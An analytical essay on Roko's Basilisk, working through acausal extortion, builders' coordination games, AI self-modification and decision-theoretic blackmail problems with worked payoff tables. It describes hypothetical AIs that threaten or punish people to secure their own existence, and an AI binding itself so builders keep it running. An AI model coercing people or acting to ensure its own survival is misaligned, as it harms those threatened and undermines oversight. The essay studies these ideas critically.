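A person's guess about whether the AI really has the policy can be wrong most of the time and still be good enough, provided she is slightly more likely to guess "yes" when it does than when it is bluffing. Suppose that being convinced of the threat makes her 30 percentage points more likely to contribute. If she has a 23% chance of becoming convinced when the AI has the policy, and a 20% chance when it is bluffing, D is 0.3 × 3, or 0.9 percentage points.

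People might manage this. Detailed simulation may be unnecessary, as in the last of the four methods of prediction on the LessWrong wiki. Raemon quotes Andrew Critch, who argues that distant agents would do better to write out arguments or proofs about each other than to run nested simulations of each other. *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, a LessWrong post of March 2026, compares such deals with ordinary bets. People trade under uncertainty all the time, and a large enough payoff may justify acting on very weak evidence about the other party.

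Punishing might also take very few resources compared with what the AI gains. *Roko's Basilisk May Work on Humans* compares the share of the universe that the AI would have to spend on punishment with the increase in the proportion of possible worlds where it exists. If punishing one person uses a billionth of what a contribution is worth to the AI, a D of about one in a billion is enough. This is probably the best argument for taking the threat seriously, because it's hard to be certain that human guesses are less informative than that.

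The same post suggests that the AI could give up even less by punishing people only in a small, randomly chosen share of universes. But a person who could predict this policy would also know that her risk of punishment was smaller. If her willingness to contribute fell in proportion, the AI's gain would shrink along with what it gives up, and punishing people would be no more attractive than before. Random punishment helps the AI only if people react to a small chance of punishment almost as strongly as to a certainty, and it cannot help if D is zero.

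Raemon, by contrast, thinks that a specific, conditional deal with a superintelligence would require a simulation that no human brain could run, and that "vaguely imagining a hypothetical future AI does not count". This may ask too much, since the inequality requires only a slight dependence, not a detailed deal. A comment on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* raises a more basic difficulty. For a trade to be acausal in both directions, what one party expects has to depend somehow on what the other actually does. This would apply to a donor's expectation too, and her general knowledge of AI does not seem to be enough. An AI that punishes and an AI that bluffs can have the same power, goal and use for resources. If that is all she knows about them, she will expect the same thing from both.

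She might try to work out which policy a powerful optimiser would choose. Her reasoning would be a crude version of the AI's own, so her conclusion might depend on the AI's policy after all. But this reasoning is circular. Punishing is worthwhile only if D is large enough, and D is large enough only if people like her can tell what the AI will do. She may conclude that the AI punishes if she assumes they can tell, but she concludes that it bluffs if she assumes they can't. *Roko's Basilisk May Work on Humans* acknowledges that a "yes" would confirm itself and that a "no" might too. It favours "yes" because many people remain deeply disturbed by the Basilisk despite the arguments against it. But their distress shows only that the idea frightens people. For it to count towards D, they would have to be less frightened if the AI were going to bluff.

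Even a slight dependence could also work against the AI. If Gerard was right that people who believed in the threat would turn on the project, accurate guesses would reduce contributions and D would be negative. An AI that could not tell whether D was slightly positive or slightly negative would have no reason to spend resources on punishment, however few it required.

The case against therefore seems stronger for people who have only a general picture of the AI, though it does not prove that D is exactly zero. The case would be weaker for someone who knew a lot about how a particular AI made its decisions, even if she knew much less than Alice knows about Bob.

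## The version without acausal reasoning: an AI built to punish, 2014

An AI designed to punish needs no further reason to punish people for choices they have already made, whereas an optimising AI does. A Less Wrong user called DanArmak raised the possibility of such an AI in November 2014, in a thread titled *xkcd on the AI box experiment*. The webcomic xkcd had just published a strip about Yudkowsky's experiment, in which someone playing a confined AI tries to talk another person into letting it out. The strip also contained a joke about the Basilisk, and the discussion soon turned to that.

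### "Why is this acausal?"

One commenter proposed a more cheerful story in which the future AI rewards people who do what it wants now. FiftyTwo asked what incentive the AI would have to reward anyone who had already helped it. TobyBartels answered that the AI will give the reward, because people would help if they had good reason to expect it, and they could have good reason only if the AI gave it.

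DanArmak was puzzled and asked, "Why is this acausal?" Someone who buys shares in a company that builds an AI will profit later if the AI works for the company. This is ordinary cause and effect, since the money helps produce the AI and the AI then produces the return. Similarly, anyone who expected an AI to conquer the world and give all the wealth to its builders would want to be one of them, because everyone else would lose out.

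JoshuaFox, who had written the wiki article on acausal trade, replied that a legal system enforces shareholders' rights long after the company has spent their money. An AI that doesn't exist yet cannot bind itself this way, and once it exists, the builders' favour is "past and gone". Repaying them would use up resources and gain the AI nothing. Fox thought only acausal trade could explain why it might repay them anyway, though he admitted that in real life this would depend on many assumptions about how well the two sides could model each other.

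DanArmak then offered a simpler argument. People design tools to do particular things, so someone who wants an AI to reward its builders can design it to do that. The Basilisk's builders likewise know that it will punish non-builders "because that's how you're building it". They build it because they fear that someone else will otherwise build it first and that it will then punish them.

DanArmak added two conditions. The builders must have a valid reason to expect that someone else will build the AI, and no other way to prevent that. DanArmak saw no strong reason to think that anyone would build such an AI, and ended by asking what the acausal argument added to this simple model.

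### The person's reasoning and the AI's

Fox mostly wanted to know why the AI would keep its side of the bargain, while DanArmak was mostly explaining why a person would help build it.

Like Roko's donor, the person doesn't need acausal reasoning, because helping now causes the AI to spare her later. She needs some evidence about what the AI will do, but people often act on evidence about the future.

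The only doubt was whether the AI would have a motive to carry out its threat. Designers can give it one by making punishment part of its goal. The AI could then punish her even if it followed causal decision theory (CDT), like Schelling's truly revengeful threatener.

DanArmak's arrangement also isn't an acausal trade as LessWrong defines it, because the two sides affect each other. The builders affect the AI by writing its program, which requires it to spare them later, and the AI affects the builders when it spares them.

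An AI designed to punish is also easier to predict. Yudkowsky thought nobody knew enough about a future AI to tell its real threats from its bluffs. The builders of a punishing AI know what they are trying to make and can publish the design, so they can meet Schelling's requirement that the target learn of the commitment before deciding.

But builders who want only contributions have the same reason to bluff as an optimising AI does, and real punishment might fall on their own friends. An outsider would want to check which program the builders actually run. This may be difficult, but she can look for ordinary evidence, such as an independent inspection. Builders who value punishment for its own sake don't have this reason to bluff.

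An AI might also have a causal reason to punish people without being designed to do so. On the old discussion page for LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, a reader, TomR, suggested in 2019 that a utilitarian AI might act against opponents who still threatened its plans. TomR imagined self-driving cars that would halve the 1.25 million annual road deaths, and asked why the AI would not eliminate 100,000 dissenters a year to save a net 500,000 lives. An AI that follows CDT could accept this reasoning because eliminating the dissenters would affect what happens next. But the reasoning doesn't apply to someone who failed to donate years earlier and is no danger to the AI now. TomR also mentioned that an AI might punish people to establish its credibility, which is Schelling's reputation motive.

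### The builders' game

If designers can build the AI to punish, each person's decision depends mainly on what she expects other people to do. In the 2014 thread, the commenter wedrifid pointed out that nobody gets punished if nobody builds the AI. But one person's refusal does not protect her, because others can still build it.

Suppose that building the AI requires contributions from many people, and that the AI will punish everyone who knew about it and did not contribute. A person loses k = 1 if she contributes and h = 10 if she is punished. Let P be the chance that enough others contribute for the AI to exist without her help.

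| The person's result | Enough others build | Too few others build |
|---|---|---|
| She builds | −1 | −1 |
| She does not build | −10 | 0 |

Building costs her 1 whatever the others do. Not building costs her 10 with probability P, so her expected loss is P × 10. Building therefore pays only if

P × h > k

which here means that P must be above 10%. Her own contribution might be the one that makes the AI possible, but this gives her no extra reason to build. In that case she would lose 1 by contributing, and nothing if she stayed out and the AI never existed.

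If nobody builds, P is zero, and anyone who started building alone would lose 1 to protect themselves against an AI that was never going to exist. If everybody builds, P is 100%, and anyone who stopped would lose 10 instead of 1. Both situations are stable because no one can do better by changing course alone. Everyone prefers the one in which nobody builds, because each person then loses nothing. When everybody builds, the danger they are protecting themselves against exists only because they are building.

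This is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do. It is not a prisoner's dilemma, because anyone who trusts the others to refuse does best by refusing too. A believable agreement not to build would therefore need no enforcement.

*Roko's Basilisk May Work on Humans* compares the threatened people's position to a prisoner's dilemma, because refusing while others comply would be so terrible that even cooperative people would give in. This is right about the left-hand column of the table. But in a prisoner's dilemma, complying would also be better when everybody else refuses, and in the right-hand column it is worse by 1.

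A coordination game can still end badly. Someone who had no idea what the others would do might put P at 50%. She would then build, because refusing would carry an expected loss of 5 and building a certain loss of 1. A harsher punishment makes building more likely. If h were 1,000, she would build whenever P was above 0.1%. People could therefore build an AI that none of them wanted, because each thought the others were frightened enough to help.

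How frightened the others would need to be depends on how many contributors the AI requires. Suppose 100 people know about the AI, 50 of them must contribute, and they decide independently. The remaining person's estimates would be as follows.

| Chance that each of the other 99 builds | P | Expected loss from not building | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | about 2% | 0.2 | Don't build |
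| 45% | about 16% | 1.6 | Build |
| 50% | 50% | 5 | Build |

She has a reason to build only if she thinks each of the others is at least 44% likely to do so. If she expects only a few enthusiasts to build, P is practically zero. In reality people influence one another, so P may depend mostly on whether a panic spreads. She could then have a reason to build even if she thought most people would probably refuse, as long as she saw more than a 10% chance of a panic large enough to produce the AI.

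### When it becomes a prisoner's dilemma

A comment on LessWrong's article proposes a "grey" AI that rewards the people who built it and tortures those who imagined it but did not build it. According to the comment, this brings back the prisoner's dilemma. Whether it does depends on who can build the AI and where the reward comes from.

The comment is right in the case of DanArmak's conquering AI. Suppose two people each have wealth worth 10, and either can build the AI alone at a cost of 1. If only one builds it, the AI takes the other's wealth and gives it to the builder. If both build it, each keeps what they had.

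| The person's result | The other builds | The other does not build |
|---|---|---|
| She builds | −1 | +9 |
| She does not build | −10 | 0 |

Building is now better for her in both columns. The other person reasons the same way, so both build and lose 1, although both would have preferred that neither had built the AI. An agreement not to build would be fragile, because each would gain 9 by secretly breaking it.

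This result occurs because, in the example, a single builder can succeed and gains at the other person's expense. If the AI needed both people to build it, someone who tried alone would lose 1, and neither would have a reason to start. If the AI created new wealth and gave 10 to every builder, both could build and come out 9 ahead, so there would be no dilemma.

### An AI that punishes nobody

People might also build a different AI. In the 2014 thread, RowanE noted that Roko's original AI would not object to people helping projects that promised not to make a Basilisk, as long as they did something. Another commenter, bogus, argued that an AI could reward its creators instead of threatening them, and that people would simply deal with that kind of AI.

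DanArmak's argument has a gap. The fear that somebody else will build a punishing AI is a reason to build an AI first, but not to make that AI punish people. If the first superintelligent AI can prevent rivals from appearing, a harmless one will protect its builders just as well and spare everybody else. A frightened builder should prefer the harmless design unless the threat of punishment would help her project finish first.

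It could help if people were leaving the work to others. Suppose the AI would be worth 5 to each person, including those who did not contribute. Each contributor still gives up 1, and enough other people are already contributing.

| The person's result | She contributes | She does not contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless AI | +4 | +5 |
| Punishing AI | +4 | −5 |

With the harmless AI, she does better by letting the others pay. If too many people think this way, the project fails and they all get nothing. The threat of punishment removes this temptation, so a project short of money might have some reason to choose a punishing design. Roko's AI was supposed to punish people for a similar reason.

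But torture would be an excessive solution to this problem. With these figures, any penalty above 1 would make contributing the better choice, and governments already collect taxes on this principle. The threat could also lose the project more support than it gained, making success less likely, if people who heard about it joined a harmless rival or tried to stop the project, as Gerard had expected in 2010.

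A harmless alternative does not rule out the bad outcome. If everybody else is already building the punishing AI, one person who supports a harmless rival will spend her own resources on it and may still be punished. Joining the others remains her best choice if she cares only about herself. But before people commit to either project, the harmless one gives them a way to get the benefits of AI without threatening anybody.

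They would still have to trust its builders. ChristianKl, replying to RowanE, doubted that a project could necessarily keep a promise not to make a Basilisk. If builders cannot control what their AI will want, they may produce a punishing AI by accident. But this also weakens the case for joining a punishing project, because the AI might not spare its contributors as planned. If there were only a 50% chance that it would spare them, the expected loss would be 1 + 5P for building and 10P for staying out. Building would then be worthwhile only if P were above 20%.

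### Would people settle on the punishing kind?

*Roko's Basilisk May Work on Humans* grew out of a Less Wrong thread in which its author asked for strong arguments against acausal extortion. A commenter in the 2026 discussion thought the popular form of the worry was really a coordination problem among the AI's builders. In the commenter's view, acausal reasoning was not essential, because once the AI existed, it could look at the physical world to see who had helped.

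The commenter thought another coordination problem would usually prevent this one. Before anyone needs to fear being left out, people have to settle on building AIs that extort rather than some other kind. That would be hard to arrange even for an attractive goal, and very few people want an AI that threatens them.

In the builders' game, let a be the chance that enough people build a superintelligent AI, and s the chance that such an AI would be of the punishing kind. P is then a × s. With k = 1 and h = 10, even a person who is certain that superintelligent AI is coming should contribute to the punishing project only if s is above 10%. If she puts a at 50%, s has to be above 20%. So she needs a reason to expect this peculiar design, as well as confidence that somebody will build superintelligent AI.

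The reply is convincing if building the AI requires the cooperation of a large part of society. It is less convincing if a small group could build it, because only that group would have to agree on the design. Everyone else would then face the threat, which is the situation wedrifid had in mind. The group would still have to get ahead of all the projects with other aims. It would also need a motive, and fear of a rival punishing AI would not explain why the group built one instead of a harmless AI.

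The person who asked the question suggested that the Basilisk's fame might make it a focal point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it. Fame does give people a shared description of the AI, but they would also have to expect one another to work on it, and the Basilisk is famous mostly as something to fear or laugh at.

The questioner also objected that nobody would have to choose to build an AI that punishes. An AI with some other goal would probably want people to make its existence more likely, and might resort to extortion on its own. The commenter answered that wanting this does not imply extortion, and was right on that point. Anyone who expects extortion from an AI that nobody designed for it is relying on the acausal argument again, and has to answer the objections to it.

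The danger also has to depend on whether people help build the AI. A commenter on *Roko's Basilisk May Work on Humans* pointed out that a powerful and hostile AI might torture people without any acausal interaction. If it tortured everyone, contributing to it would not protect anyone. The 2026 commenter made a similar point about AIs that might kill everybody, including their builders. People gain nothing by joining such a project out of fear, so in that respect a ban should be easier to agree on than if the AI spared those who helped.

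### What the acausal argument adds

DanArmak had asked whether the acausal argument tells people to cooperate with an AI that they don't expect anyone to build, to cooperate more than they otherwise would, or to cooperate in other situations. In both versions, someone deciding whether to contribute weighs k against P × h. The acausal argument gives her an additional reason to contribute only if it raises P.

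Acausal reasoning could raise P by adding AIs that nobody designed to punish people. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligent AI, and that 1% of the AIs people might build would have punishment as a goal. P is then 0.5%, and her expected loss from not contributing is 0.05, far less than the cost of 1. If she then becomes convinced that another 30% of those AIs would punish non-contributors for acausal reasons, whatever their main goal was, P rises to 15.5%. Her expected loss rises to 1.55, so contributing becomes worthwhile. Roko's argument was alarming because it applied even to an AI that people had built for the good of humanity.

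The additional 30% is also the doubtful part of the estimate, because Yudkowsky's objections apply to all of those AIs. They don't apply to the 1%, which would punish because they were designed to. The AI therefore has a much more secure reason to punish in the builders' version than in Roko's, where it is hard to explain why the AI would carry out its threat. But the builders' version depends on people wanting to build a very strange machine, which Roko's doesn't require.

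Neither version gives people a reason to help an AI that they are sure nobody will build, at least if they are worried only about what happens in their own world. Jiro, another participant in the 2014 thread, thought Roko's threat was about building the AI sooner. In the builders' game, people can escape by all refusing together, but they can't if the AI is coming anyway and punishes them for the delay. This follows from the assumption that the AI is inevitable. If people assumed the same about an AI designed to punish, P would be close to 100% and they would reach the same conclusion without acausal reasoning.

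Acausal reasoning might also apply among the builders, where it would favour refusing to build the AI. *Humans do acausal coordination all the time*, a forum post, gives the example of voting. One vote will almost certainly not decide an election, but a voter may reason that people who share her views tend to think as she does, so if she stays at home, they all will.

The same reasoning applies to the earlier example, in which 50 of 100 people have to contribute. Suppose 60 of them think so alike that they will all make the same choice. If they build, the AI will exist and each of them will lose 1. If they refuse, only 40 people are left to contribute, so the AI cannot exist and the 60 lose nothing. A person in this group who followed a logical decision theory would refuse. Under CDT, she would treat the other 59 choices as fixed and would build if she expected those people to build. If only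 40 people thought alike, refusing would not guarantee their safety, because the other 60 could still build the AI.

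## Whether the AI's decision rule must be fixed in advance, 2014 to 2026

According to the LessWrong wiki article *Roko's basilisk*, the commenters of 2010 saw no real reason for the AI to follow through on its threat. Spelled out, their objection runs as follows:

1. The AI can punish people only once it exists, and by then each of them has either contributed or not.
2. Punishing takes resources, and an optimising AI values it only for the contributions it brings in.
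3. An AI that is free to choose afresh at that point will therefore not punish anybody, and people who understand this have no reason to fear it.

The objection fails if something has already settled what the AI will do, or if the AI follows a decision rule under which it would freely choose to punish even that late.

### Three moments

In the earlier example of a thousand people who foresee the AI, a policy of punishing raises the number of contributors from 100 to 120. This leaves the AI 1,120 better off, after subtracting 1 for each person punished. The table shows how much better or worse punishing looks than never punishing at three moments.

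| Moment | AI that follows CDT | Updateless AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before people choose | Would commit to punishing if it could (+1,120) | Punish (+1,120) |
| When the AI starts running | Don't commit (−880 to −900) | Punish (+1,120) |
| After it learns what people did | Don't punish (−1 per person) | Punish (+1,120) |

The CDT entry in that row is hypothetical, because the AI does not exist before people choose. The entry describes a program that could already bind itself and let people know, as Schelling's driver does when he speeds up. That commitment would cause 20 more people to contribute. Once the AI is running, it may not yet know how many people contributed, but it cannot change that number, so committing to punish the rest would leave it 880 or 900 worse off with no gain.

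An updateless AI makes the same calculation whenever it decides, because it ignores what it has learned in the meantime. If people responded only to a frightening idea of the AI and not to its real policy, an updateless AI wouldn't punish them.

### Before people choose, or before the AI looks?

In the 2014 thread *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, Jiro tried to defend the Basilisk against the objection by arguing that an agent can gain from binding itself to do something useless or harmful, if this makes it better off on average across all possible worlds. The AI wastes some resources punishing people in the worlds where they refuse, but in exchange there are more worlds where they give in. Jiro compared the AI to terrorists whose ideology makes them act irrationally. Acting on it harms them, but other people are more likely to listen to them because they hold it.

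The commenter bogus replied that precommitment becomes "quite redundant" in an acausal setting, because the AI's bargaining position "is whatever it is" and so is the person's. The commenter suggested that the two sides might make all the efficient trades and no others. This idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people who can bargain freely will find the deals that benefit them jointly. Torturing people who refuse the AI's demands is unlikely to be such a deal.

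Jiro answered that the AI can commit itself even after people have acted, as long as it doesn't yet know what they did and their decision is "still inside a box that it has not yet opened". An AI that commits itself before looking would tend to find that people had contributed, just as agents who take one box in Newcomb's problem usually find it full.

bogus doubted that an AI could exploit its ignorance like this. The parties to an acausal trade simply have certain logical properties or lack them, such as being an agent that takes one box. wedrifid agreed that the time of such a decision is irrelevant, and added that "you cannot precommit to things until you exist", however good one's acausal reasoning is.

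Jiro and bogus were partly talking about different kinds of AI. If the AI follows CDT, Jiro's condition is too weak, since the AI can't affect people's choices whether or not it has looked at them. If the AI is updateless, bogus is right that it doesn't need to commit itself at all. Jiro's condition matters for an AI between these two, which considers logical links between its decision and people's choices but also takes account of everything it has learned before it decides. Before this AI learns what a particular woman did, it can reason that if it is the punishing kind, she probably foresaw this and contributed. Once it knows that she refused, punishing her has only downsides. It would therefore want to commit itself to punishing before it finds out.

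The AI might not have long to settle on its decision rule. To be superintelligent, it would have to know a great deal about the world, and it might learn who had supported its development before it ever considered punishing anyone. It could still adopt a general rule of punishing whoever had refused, without knowing their names, but only if it thought of the rule before learning who they were.

Freethought Blogs calls "precommitment" a misnomer for much the same reason as bogus does, since under timeless decision theory a commitment can come after the prediction. The blog adds that humans have no airtight way to make commitments after the fact but that an AI might. The commitment doesn't have to be a special power, though the blog makes it sound like one. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains that someone who binds himself to take one box turns his future self into an automaton that carries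 out the plan without deciding anything. An updateless AI, by contrast, still makes a decision when the time comes, based on which policy would have been best. Its decision depends on the rule it uses at that point, so the next problem is how it would come to have that rule.

### How an AI that follows CDT would rewrite itself

The AI might start out with CDT and then replace it. The blog post *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* claims that any sufficiently powerful intelligence built to use CDT would soon modify itself to stop using it. Soares and Fallenstein show why such an AI might do this, and why it would change less than one might expect.

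In the example of the copied agent, suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and the AI can rewrite its own program either before or after somebody copies it. Under CDT, it will rewrite itself to cooperate if it gets the chance before the copying, because the copy will inherit the change. If it gets the chance only afterwards, it won't, because a rewrite would no longer cause the other player to change. It then defects and gets 1, although its goals haven't changed.

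An AI that rewrites itself under CDT will therefore adopt a better rule only for dealings that begin after the rewrite. It will take one box if the predictor studied its new program, but it will still take both if she relied on the old one. The date of the prediction matters less than the version of the program it was based on. If she makes her prediction next week from a copy she saved last week, nothing the AI does in between will affect that prediction, so under CDT the AI has no reason to prepare for it.

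### Retro blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein built two blackmail problems to show how much harm this limitation can do. In the simpler one, counterfactual blackmail, an AI has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher obtains its source code, which lets her predict its behaviour perfectly. She has also written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost her and the AI at least $150 million each. If she releases the virus, it will stay inactive for a day, during which the AI can stop it only by sending her $100 million. After releasing it, she would send the AI a message proving that the virus is out and demanding the money. She is honest and very cautious, and she will release the virus only if she is quite sure that the AI will pay.

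Once the virus is out, an AI that follows CDT pays 100 million to avoid losing 150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. She would not have released it against an AI that was going to refuse, so that AI would lose nothing. An AI that follows CDT can see this too, so if someone were about to steal its code, it would pay for a chance to bind itself to refuse.

In the second problem, retro blackmail, the AI gets a chance to rewrite itself and doesn't take it. The virus and the sums are the same, but the researcher now has a copy of the AI's original source code. The chance comes after she takes the copy and before she decides about the virus. She knows about it and allows for it in her prediction.

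It seems obvious that the AI should rewrite itself to refuse. The researcher would then see from the original code that this is the sort of AI that makes such a change, and she would leave it alone. But an AI that follows CDT reasons that her decision depends on what the copy would do, which it cannot influence:

| | The copy would refuse | The copy would pay |
|---|---|---|
| The AI rewrites itself to refuse | No blackmail, loses nothing | Blackmail, loses $150 million |
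| The AI leaves itself alone | No blackmail, loses nothing | Blackmail, loses $100 million |

The AI never gains by rewriting itself and might lose $50 million. If it is certain that the copy would pay, it would spend up to $49 million to avoid becoming an agent that refuses to pay. The researcher predicts this, releases the virus and collects her money.

Soares and Fallenstein point out that the AI would turn down the chance to modify itself even if the offer came before the researcher had seen the original code. That code dates from the AI's creation, so nothing the AI does afterwards can change it.

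Soares and Fallenstein infer that designers cannot leave it to an AI to improve its own decision theory, because an AI that starts with something like CDT will fix some of its faults but keep this one. A version of CDT that picks the best policy in advance would refuse to pay in counterfactual blackmail, but it would still pay in retro blackmail because it would treat the copy's behaviour as independent of its own. They think the AI also has to take into account the logical link between itself and the copy.

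A causal decision theorist might reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that the researcher has set up the case to penalize rational agents. Even if that is right, an AI that follows CDT would not rewrite itself to escape the penalty, and this is the point that bears on the Basilisk.

### An AI that comes after the people it would threaten

The same reasoning can apply to Roko's AI, although there the AI makes the threat and people make the prediction. Suppose the AI starts with CDT and can rewrite itself on its first day. By then, the people Roko worried about have all given their money or kept it. They based their expectations on what they had read and imagined, and nothing the AI does on its first day can change those expectations. The AI would therefore not rewrite itself to punish non-contributors, because it would lose at least 880 in the earlier example and gain nothing.

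The AI might well adopt a policy of threatening people who could still help or hinder it, since they could learn about the new rule and respond to it. But someone who refused years earlier is, like the researcher's copy, beyond the influence of any rewrite. Soares and Fallenstein regard this limitation as a serious defect in CDT, but it would protect Roko's donors.

Their distinction between choosing by policy and counting logical links also shows how much Roko needs to assume about the AI's decision rule. The next table shows whether, reputation aside, an optimising AI would punish people who chose before it existed.

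| | Decides in the light of all it has learned | Chooses the policy that was best beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only what it causes | No | No |
| Also counts logical links | Only if it bound itself before learning what people did | Yes, if enough contributions depend on the policy |

If the AI counts only what it causes, choosing by policy changes nothing, because no policy it chooses can influence people who lived before it. If it counts logical links but decides using everything it has learned, it will not punish someone it knows did not contribute. To punish that person without having committed itself beforehand, the AI must both count logical links and choose by policy.

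### Would a superintelligence become timeless anyway?

In the 2026 discussion of acausal extortion, a commenter used the same limitation to argue that superintelligences would not automatically become acausal blackmailers. The commenter agreed that an AI that started with CDT would have an incentive to become an agent that makes acausal deals, but only deals that begin after the change. The questioner described the result as a hybrid, causal about the past and timeless about the future, and gave two reasons for doubting that a superintelligence would stay that way.

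One was that the AI might have learned timeless decision theory before it became superintelligent, and would then have no reason to return to the hybrid. The other was that an AI might reach superintelligence with causal decision theory, realise that acausal blackmail would let it exist in a larger share of possible worlds, and so switch to timeless decision theory.

The commenter found both reasons close to magical thinking. The commenter argued that an AI, like a human, can learn about a decision theory without adopting it, and that an AI that follows CDT would not see possible worlds as a reason to switch. The questioner found this hard to accept, because a superintelligence would be strangely limited if it ignored things such as the many branches of reality in quantum mechanics. The commenter replied that those branches differ from the possible worlds that matter in timeless decision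 theory.

The commenter seems to be right about this. An AI could believe in other branches, and even care a great deal about them, while believing that nothing it does here affects them. However much its goals make it care about those branches, its decision rule determines whether it takes any link with them into account. If it follows CDT, it will not change that rule to gain influence that is impossible under CDT.

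The questioner also argued that timeless agents "win", so any process that favoured hybrids would favour timeless agents too. The two kinds of AI behave alike in dealings that start after they begin running, so no one could tell them apart by testing them on such dealings. In Roko's case, the only difference is that the timeless AI may spend resources on punishing people for the past. Within a single world, this gives the hybrid a small advantage. The timeless AI makes up for it only if people have been more willing to build timeless AIs because they would punish, so the argument again depends on whether people can tell what an AI will do.

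The remaining case is an AI that has a timeless or updateless rule from early on and never needs to convert. The commenter accepted that such an AI could be highly effective and approve of its own design, but did not think one would appear unless somebody built that reasoning into it. *Understanding Trust* gives some support to the idea that the rule would then last. In it, Demski studies which properties of an agent persist when the agent can modify itself, and sketches basic results for several versions of updateless decision theory. If these results hold for real systems, an AI that starts out updateless may well stay updateless.

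### Where an updateless AI starts from

An updateless AI needs a set of starting beliefs, called a prior, to judge a policy as if it had not yet observed anything. Its judgment can depend on what the prior includes, and in particular on whether the AI treats its own existence as an observation.

Suppose existing is worth 1,000 to the AI, and it gains another 2 for each month it arrives early. A policy of punishing non-contributors would raise its chance of existing from 50% to 52% and make it arrive six months earlier. The AI would lose 10 by carrying out the punishments.

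| What the AI takes as given | Never punish | Punish | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither that it exists nor when it arrived | 500 | 521 | +21 |
| That it exists, but not when it arrived | 1,000 | 1,002 | +2 |
| That it exists and when it arrived | 1,000 | 990 | −10 |

The AI in the top row counts worlds where nobody ever built it. It credits the policy with making those worlds less likely, even though it knows it is not in one of them. The AI in the middle row counts only the benefit of being built sooner, and the AI in the bottom row has nothing left to gain. All three could be called updateless about what individual people did.

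Jiro and wedrifid had a similar disagreement in 2014; wedrifid thought an AI could use acausal reasoning to cause itself to exist at all, not just to exist sooner. The user bogus had argued that people who know they will refuse can also know that nobody will build the AI. Jiro answered that the AI would be committed to punishing them even if they refused, so refusing wouldn't guarantee their safety. But if everyone's refusal prevents the AI from existing, it never carries out its commitment. In that case, whether the AI should have made the commitment depends on the top row, where worlds without the AI count.

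Parfit's hitchhiker gives some reason to count situations that an agent knows did not happen. The traveller who pays in town does so because of one such situation, in which the driver leaves him behind. If that is sensible, perhaps an AI should take account of the possibility that nobody built it.

However, the traveller was once in the desert, not knowing whether the driver would take him, so in town he is only going back to beliefs he used to hold. The AI has never been unsure whether it would exist, so its designers would have to give it such beliefs, or it would have to construct them itself, and it is far from clear which ones would be right. If the starting beliefs contain too much information about people in the years before the AI, a powerful enough reasoner may be able to work out what those people did, and the punishment becomes pointless again. If they contain too little, the AI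 can't tell whether its threat would attract contributors or drive them away.

wedrifid admitted that acausal trade gets "a tad tricky" once logical uncertainty comes into it. This is uncertainty about the results of reasoning that one hasn't done yet, and an AI that set out to ignore what people did would have to decide which of its own deductions to ignore as well. bogus doubted that anybody understood acausal trade.

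Designers could also give the AI starting beliefs that include everything known about the world when they switch it on. It would then keep its word and resist blackmail in later dealings, much as an updateless agent should, but it would have no reason to punish anyone for earlier choices. This limited updatelessness would not make it a Basilisk, because Roko's argument requires an AI whose starting beliefs leave open what people did before it existed.

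### Ways to fix the rule

The AI's treatment of non-contributors could come from its builders, from changes it makes to itself, or from its decision theory. These three sources differ in how they could influence someone deciding, before the AI exists, whether to contribute.

| How the AI comes to punish | Possible influence on people who choose before it exists |
|---|---|
| Builders design it to punish and say so while people are still choosing | Causal |
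| The AI rewrites itself after it starts running | None by causal means |
| The AI's decision theory favours punishing when the time comes | Acausal only |

Builders can avoid wedrifid's difficulty because they exist while people are still choosing and can publish their design. They could add a fixed instruction to punish without making punishment part of the AI's goal.

Builders might also give the AI an updateless rule with an early prior without intending it to punish anybody. Installing the rule would be an ordinary causal act, but any influence on people who had already chosen would be acausal, and those people would have had to anticipate both the builders' decision and the AI's. Suppose a woman is sure that an AI with this rule would punish her, and that the punishment would mean a loss of 10. If she thinks there is only a one in five chance that the AI will have the rule, her expected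 loss is 2, even if she is certain that somebody will build an AI. So the builders don't have to fix this kind of AI's rule before people choose, but people need some way of predicting it.

Self-modification could even lead an AI to rule out punishment. Jiro suggested that an AI still under development might bind itself never to torture anyone, because people would then be more likely to let it survive until it was powerful. An AI that follows CDT could accept this argument, since the commitment could still affect its builders' decision about whether to keep it running. The builders would need a way to check that the commitment was real and that the AI could not remove it later.

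## Whether the person threatened should refuse, 2010 to the present

In 2010 Yudkowsky told people to ignore acausal blackmail. He called the advice obvious but admitted that nobody had yet proved it formally. If the advice is sound, an optimising AI gains nothing by threatening people who will follow it. But refusing looks foolish when the demand is small and the punishment would be terrible, so defenders of logical decision theory had to explain why a rational person would refuse.

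Soares and Fallenstein began the discussion in 2014 with two blackmail problems in which an AI loses money because it would pay if blackmailed. Yudkowsky and Soares adapted the idea in 2017 into a case they call mechanical blackmail, and most of the later argument is about similar cases.

### Mechanical blackmail

A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that would publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once she starts the program, only the target can stop it, and only by sending her $1,000 within 24 hours. The program notifies the target by letter. The blackmailer wants the money but doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the target will pay. First, suppose her predictions are perfect.

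A target who follows CDT pays for the same reason as the AI in Soares and Fallenstein's problems, which is that the program is already running and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer sent the letter because she foresaw that the target would pay.

A target who follows functional decision theory considers what would happen if her decision procedure led her to pay or to refuse on seeing such a letter. The blackmailer predicts her choice, starting the program and collecting $1,000 if she would pay but leaving her alone if she would refuse. She loses nothing by refusing, so she is someone who would refuse, and the blackmailer never sends her the letter.

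The reasoning also holds, within limits, if the blackmailer sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer. When that happens, the refuser gets a letter, still refuses to pay and loses $1,000,000.

| Chance of mistaking a refuser for a payer | Average loss from refusing | Loss from paying | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 | Pay |

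Yudkowsky and Soares give the last error rate as 0.011%, but at that rate refusing would lose only $110 on average, so they presumably meant 0.11%. The two policies do equally well at 0.1%, which is the demand divided by the harm.

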